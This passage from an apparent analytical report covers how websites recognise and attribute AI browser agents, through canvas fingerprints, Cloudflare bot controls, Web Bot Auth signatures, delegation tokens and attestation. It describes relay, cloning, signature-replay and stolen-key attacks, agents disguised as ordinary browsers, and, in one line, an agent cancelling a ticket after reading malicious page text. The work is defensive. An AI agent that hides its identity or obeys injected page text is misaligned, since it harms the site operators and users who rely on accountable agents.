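More elaborate drawings distinguish browsers better but are less stable. In the French data, the most complex canvas provided about 9.2 bits and stayed the same in 92.2% of comparisons between successive fingerprints. The simplest provided about 7.8 bits and stayed the same in 98.6%. A site that required an exact match with the complex canvas could reject a genuine browser up to 8% of the time.

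The challenge shows that the visitor can produce the right drawing now, but not that other visitors can't. Identical PCs draw the same canvas, so a cloned agent on the same type of server would probably pass any drawing challenge that the original passes. Timing the graphics processor might reveal that the clone was on different hardware, but this check would also reject the original if it had moved to different hardware. An agent can also answer a fresh challenge with a cryptographic signature, which requires a secret key that a similar machine doesn't have.

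An attacker without a matching machine can still try a relay attack, which passes the site's challenge to the victim's browser and returns the answer. Andriamilanto and colleagues report that attackers have used relays against other kinds of two-factor login, though relaying a canvas challenge may take substantial resources in practice. They suggest measuring how long the answer takes to arrive, but leave the test's design to future work. *Dual Study of Canvas Fingerprinting Based Authentication* (2024) reports another attack that overcame canvas challenges.

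### Imitations and exact copies

In human biometrics, showing a sensor a fake or altered trait is called a presentation attack. An attacker might press a silicone copy of someone else's fingerprint onto a scanner. The silicone has no pulse or sweat, so some scanners look for signs of a living finger.

Spoofed browser attributes are imitations in the same sense. The software reports that it is running on an iPhone, but the computer has the wrong screen, and a site can look for the mismatch. A cloned virtual machine has no such mismatch because it runs the same browser with the same settings and stored data. A test for signs of life doesn't help either, since the clone is running just as the original is. The detection rates for inconsistent bots therefore can't be used to estimate how well a site could detect a clone.

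If an operator duplicates a running agent, it may not be clear which copy is the original. Both have the same history up to that moment, so either could reasonably count as the one the site enrolled. This differs from a silicone finger, which is always an imitation of a real one.

If someone copies an agent's fingerprint, the operator can give the agent a new one in minutes, whereas a person can't replace a finger. The site then has to enrol the agent again, and it needs other proof that the request comes from the rightful operator and not from whoever made the copy.

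## Deployed bot detection and signed identities

Many websites leave bot detection to a provider such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic on its way to a site. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. These providers mostly sort automated visitors into categories and named products. Some vendors have begun to issue identifiers for their agents, such as cryptographic signatures, so that sites don't have to infer a visitor's identity from measured traits.

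### Cloudflare's free tools against seven agents

Wang and colleagues enabled two free Cloudflare controls on their test site and had the seven agents from their classifier experiment visit it. AI Crawl Control lets a site block chosen AI crawlers and assistants by name, and Block AI Bots blocks all AI crawlers with a single setting.

| Agent | Completed the tasks? | What Cloudflare blocked |
|---|---|---|
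| Manus | No | The agent itself |
| ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Some requests labelled ChatGPT-User |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Requests from Anthropic's servers, labelled ClaudeBot |
| Comet | Yes | Requests from Perplexity's servers, labelled Perplexity-User |
| Atlas, Browser Use, Skyvern | Yes | Nothing |

Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare recognised it because it identifies itself.

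The results for Claude and Comet could easily mislead a site's staff. Cloudflare blocked requests from the vendors' own servers while the agents in the user's browser kept working. Staff who saw a blocked ClaudeBot request in the log might conclude that Cloudflare had stopped Claude, when Claude had finished its task.

The test shows what a small site gets from free switches. It is weaker evidence about what Cloudflare can recognise, because a provider may recognise an agent and still let it in. ChatGPT Agent, for example, signs its requests, so Cloudflare could presumably identify it. Paid plans might do better, although Fayolle and colleagues report that the paid versions of Bot Fight Mode, another free tool, add controls but use the same detection technology.

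### What detection providers recognise

Cloudflare's bot directory lists named bots, not individual copies. An entry can include the name the bot gives in its headers, the location of its public keys, and whether its operator controls it directly or lets end users control it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a class of "signed agents". End users direct these agents, but the platform that runs the browser signs their requests.

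Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) announced ongoing checks on whether verified bots respect a site's preferences, such as its crawling rules and requests to slow down. Cloudflare reasoned that a bot's identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour. If such checks cover a whole product, one customer's misuse could count against all its other customers.

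Other detection companies, including HUMAN and DataDome, sell tools for managing AI agents. According to Wang and colleagues, these tools combine rules, challenges and machine learning to detect AI traffic. Detecting an agent doesn't require telling two copies of it apart.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) acknowledges that agents act for millions of people while sites see only an intermediary. Three days later, Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reported that sites can now use a Hashed User ID to act on one account behind a shared agent. The name suggests a code computed from the customer's account. With such a code, the staff in the ticket case could block one customer instead of a whole product, though the code would still identify an account and not an agent instance.

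### How an agent signs a request

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature came from the private one. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard also known as RFC 9421, defines how to sign parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is a set of rules for using such signatures to identify bots. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of those rules, describe a process that works roughly like this:

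1. The vendor publishes its public keys in a directory, normally at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent lists the parts it will sign. These must include the site's domain name or the full address of the page, as well as the address of the key directory.
3. The agent adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key. It signs all of this with the private key.
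4. It sends the signature, the list of signed parts and the directory's address in three headers.
5. The site fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy, and finds the right key.
6. The site reconstructs the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part on the way.

A valid signature shows that someone with one of the vendor's private keys signed those parts. Which parts were signed matters a great deal for the cancelled ticket.

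| Part of the cancellation request | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|
| The airline's domain name | Always |
| The key directory's address, the time of signing and the expiry time | Always |
| The page and the type of request | Only if the agent includes them |
| The contents of the form, such as the booking number | Only if the agent adds a hash of them |

A minimal signature therefore wouldn't prove that the agent asked to cancel any ticket. Meunier and Major warn that anyone who observes a minimally signed request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. They recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and the signature in one of their examples lasts about three hours. Someone who copied such a signature from a fare search at noon could attach it to a cancellation at half past two. To copy it, they would need access to the agent's machine,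 a proxy or the site's records, because the connection is normally encrypted. Signing the page address and a hash of the form would prevent this misuse.

### Standards and adoption in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group for Web Bot Auth. According to its charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026. It was behind schedule by September, when it made the draft by Meunier and Major an official working-group document but had not yet submitted it.

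Vendors can use the protocol before it becomes a standard, but few seem to have done so. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six of the 30 explicitly use Chrome-like browser names and home or local IP addresses, which makes them look like ordinary visitors. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't use the protocol. OpenAI makes both Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, so a site can't assume that all of a company's products sign their requests.

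Adoption may have risen since that survey. Detection providers increasingly support Web Bot Auth, and one of the draft's two authors works at Google. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers are backing PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents. This support is encouraging, but a site benefits only when the agents that visit it sign.

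### What a key identifies

In most cases, a Web Bot Auth key identifies a vendor or a product. The working group's charter covers authenticating a bot as belonging to a company, developer or product, and explicitly excludes authenticating the end user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) similarly describes the protocol as authenticating the agent platform. If all Manus sessions used one key, a website could not tell them apart by their signatures any better than by their browser fingerprints.

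Meunier and Major recommend that each automated client have its own key pair to support attribution. But they advise against long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary, because sites could use them for tracking. In their August version, they prohibited keys tied to a specific person. In the September version, they replaced this prohibition with an explanation that such keys expose personal information.

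In one of their examples, an agent belonging to an individual, Alice, uses a remote browser, and the agent and the browser each sign the request with their own key. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

### Instance keys, delegation tokens and attestation

A vendor could give every instance its own key, but publishing all the keys in one directory would be impractical. A key in the draft's sample directory takes about 180 bytes, so a directory for 10 million instances would be about 1.8 gigabytes. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the size of the directories they accept.

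Pauly (2026) asked another IETF group to consider a header called Signature-Key, which would offer two ways around this problem. In the first, the agent includes a public key in the request without giving a name. An instance could create its own key pair on first launch and use it on every visit, like the stored random number discussed earlier. A site could copy the random number to pose as the instance elsewhere, but it couldn't do this with the key pair because it never sees the private key. In the second, the vendor signs a token that vouches for a separate key. The site could then learn which vendor is responsible and, if each instance has its own key, which instance is visiting.

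Engineers are developing similar methods for cloud software. An IETF draft by Sheffer (2026) combines HTTP signatures with identity tokens for workloads, which are pieces of running software.

Delegation tokens instead show whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes headers that declare the agent's identity, its user and its intent, together with such a token. An airline could refuse to cancel a ticket unless the token came from the ticket holder. This would stop a stranger's agent, but not an attacker who had hijacked the ticket holder's own agent, which would have a valid token. The proposed token is also a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it.

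Hardware attestation could make keys harder to copy. A security chip creates a private key that software can't normally extract, and uses it to sign statements about the machine or the software running on it. Copying a virtual machine's disk would not copy the key. But the key belongs to the chip, so attestation has the same weakness as a hardware fingerprint, and an instance that moves to another host gets a different key. An attacker who controls the machine might also be able to make the chip sign requests without extracting the key.

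| Identifier | What it identifies | After a move to a new host | If someone copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product key | The vendor or product | Stays the same | The thief can pose as any instance of the product |
| Key created by each instance | The instance and any clone that has the key | Stays the same if the operator moves the key | The thief can pose as that instance |
| Delegation token | The user and the permission given | Stays the same until it expires | The thief can use the same permission |
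| Key locked in a chip | The host | Changes | Copying is very difficult |

### Signatures judged by the biometric criteria

Signatures are weakest on universality, because an agent has one only if its developer chooses to sign. But every agent that visits a site sends some network fingerprint, even if a poor one.

Whoever issues the keys largely determines how distinctive and permanent a signed identity is. A vendor can use one key for every customer or a separate key for each session, and can keep a key for years or replace it daily. A site can still recognise an agent after its key is replaced, because under Web Bot Auth the site identifies the agent by the address of the key directory. The sample key in the draft is valid for 30 days, but the address can stay the same for as long as the vendor likes. An agent's measured traits, by contrast, may change with its next task or software update.

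Signatures also work well for verification. A stranger has a negligible chance of guessing a valid signature. False rejections happen for ordinary reasons, such as a proxy rewriting a signed header. If a vendor's key directory goes offline, sites without a saved copy can't verify any of that vendor's agents. Meunier and Major therefore tell sites to treat an unverified request differently from one whose signature is wrong.

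A stolen private key defeats attribution, because the thief's signatures are as valid as the owner's. The protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately. The vendor can remove it from the directory, but a site may continue to accept it until the site's saved copy of the directory expires, which the sample directory sets at one day. Even without theft, a signature proves only that somebody used the key. Xu and Li point out that an ordinary scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity, so the site can't be sure that a language model was involved.

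A dishonest operator can even more easily set up a new directory at a new address or not sign at all. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Jain and colleagues described this limitation of passwords and keys in 2004.

Wang and colleagues therefore argue that sites still need fingerprints as a fallback for unsigned traffic. I find this convincing for detecting agents and recognising products, but the staff can't learn from a fingerprint whom to hold responsible. They might learn from typing speed that the visitor was Skyvern, but anyone can download and run Skyvern, and its developers may have no record of who did. The staff can at least trace a signature to a domain whose owner vouches for the key.

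Fingerprints can also help check signatures. If a request had OpenAI's signature but came from a browser with 64 cores and a hundred fonts, instead of ChatGPT Agent's usual 13 cores and single font, the staff would have reason to suspect a stolen key or a replayed signature. OpenAI might also have changed its servers, so they should check with OpenAI before accusing anyone.

A missing signature is much less informative. Meunier and Major argue that a site learns nothing about a sender from an unsigned request, since most requests are unsigned. They are clearly right about visitors in general, but this may be too strict for a product known to sign every request, because an unsigned visitor with that product's fingerprint could be an impostor.

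### From a signed request to one session

Although a product key doesn't identify an instance, the vendor's logs may do so. Suppose the request to cancel the ticket had a valid signature from a vendor whose agents run on its own servers:

1. The airline keeps the request, including its signature, the time of signing and the address of the key directory.
2. The staff send these details to the owner of the directory's domain.
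3. The vendor searches its logs for the session that sent a request with that signature.
4. The vendor finds the account that started the session, and its records may show what the user asked for.

The last step could show whether the user asked for the cancellation or the agent cancelled after reading malicious text on a web page, which no fingerprint could show.

The search works best if every signature is different. One common signing method, Ed25519, always produces the same signature for the same text and key. If two sessions contact the airline in the same second and sign only the required parts with the same lifetime, their signatures will be identical and the vendor may find two candidates. Including a random number in each signature prevents this. In August, Meunier and Major recommended adding one, mainly to prevent replays, but their September version does not itself require one.

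A unique signature can be traced to a customer only if the vendor logged which session produced it, kept the log, and is willing to share it or a court can compel it to. The airline can prove to others that someone with the vendor's key signed the request, because the airline doesn't have that key and couldn't have forged the signature. It can't prove in the same way which customer the signature is linked to, so it has to trust the vendor, which may prefer to blame a customer rather than a fault in its own agent.

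If the agent runs on the user's own computer, the vendor may have no record of individual page requests. An unsigned request from that computer can be traced to an internet connection at best, whereas a signed request from a remote browser service can be traced to a customer account.

### Privacy and acceptability

People who use agents may be less willing to accept fingerprinting than the companies that sell agents, because an agent in the user's own browser shares the user's fingerprint. A site that stores the browser fingerprint of Claude for Chrome can use it to recognise the same person the next day, when no agent is involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* says it is nearly impossible to tell an agent from its user by their actions. Differences in typing and pointing suggest that this is too pessimistic, but they don't solve the privacy problem.

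Data-protection authorities treat device fingerprinting much like cookies. In a 2014 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national authorities, concluded that the EU's consent rule for cookies also applies to fingerprinting. A site therefore needs consent unless an exemption applies, such as when the fingerprinting is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, confirmed a broad reading of this rule in guidelines it finalised in 2024. That December, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office called fingerprinting an unfair way to track people online because it is likely to reduce their choice and control.

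An airline might argue that it needs to check for automated fraud when someone cancels a ticket. Long-term attribution would require it to store every visitor's fingerprint permanently in case one of them later turns out to be a culprit, which would probably be harder to justify. An agent could also click "accept" on a site's consent notice without its user ever seeing it, and it is unclear whether that should count as the user's agreement.

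A site can check a signature without measuring the user's device, and a key shared by every instance of a product reveals little about any one person. A separate key for each instance would be more intrusive. If a personal agent used the same key everywhere, websites could combine their records of its visits to profile its owner. Using a different key for each site would prevent this and still let each site recognise a returning agent.

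Some engineers want sites to learn even less. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) proposes a way for sites to admit bots they want without linking a request to a specific sender. The working group scheduled 40 minutes each for this proposal and for signed identities at its July meeting (IETF, 2026). Anonymous authentication would suit a site that only wants to keep out abusive traffic. But if an agent admitted this way cancelled a stranger's ticket, the airline would have no signed identity to take to a vendor.
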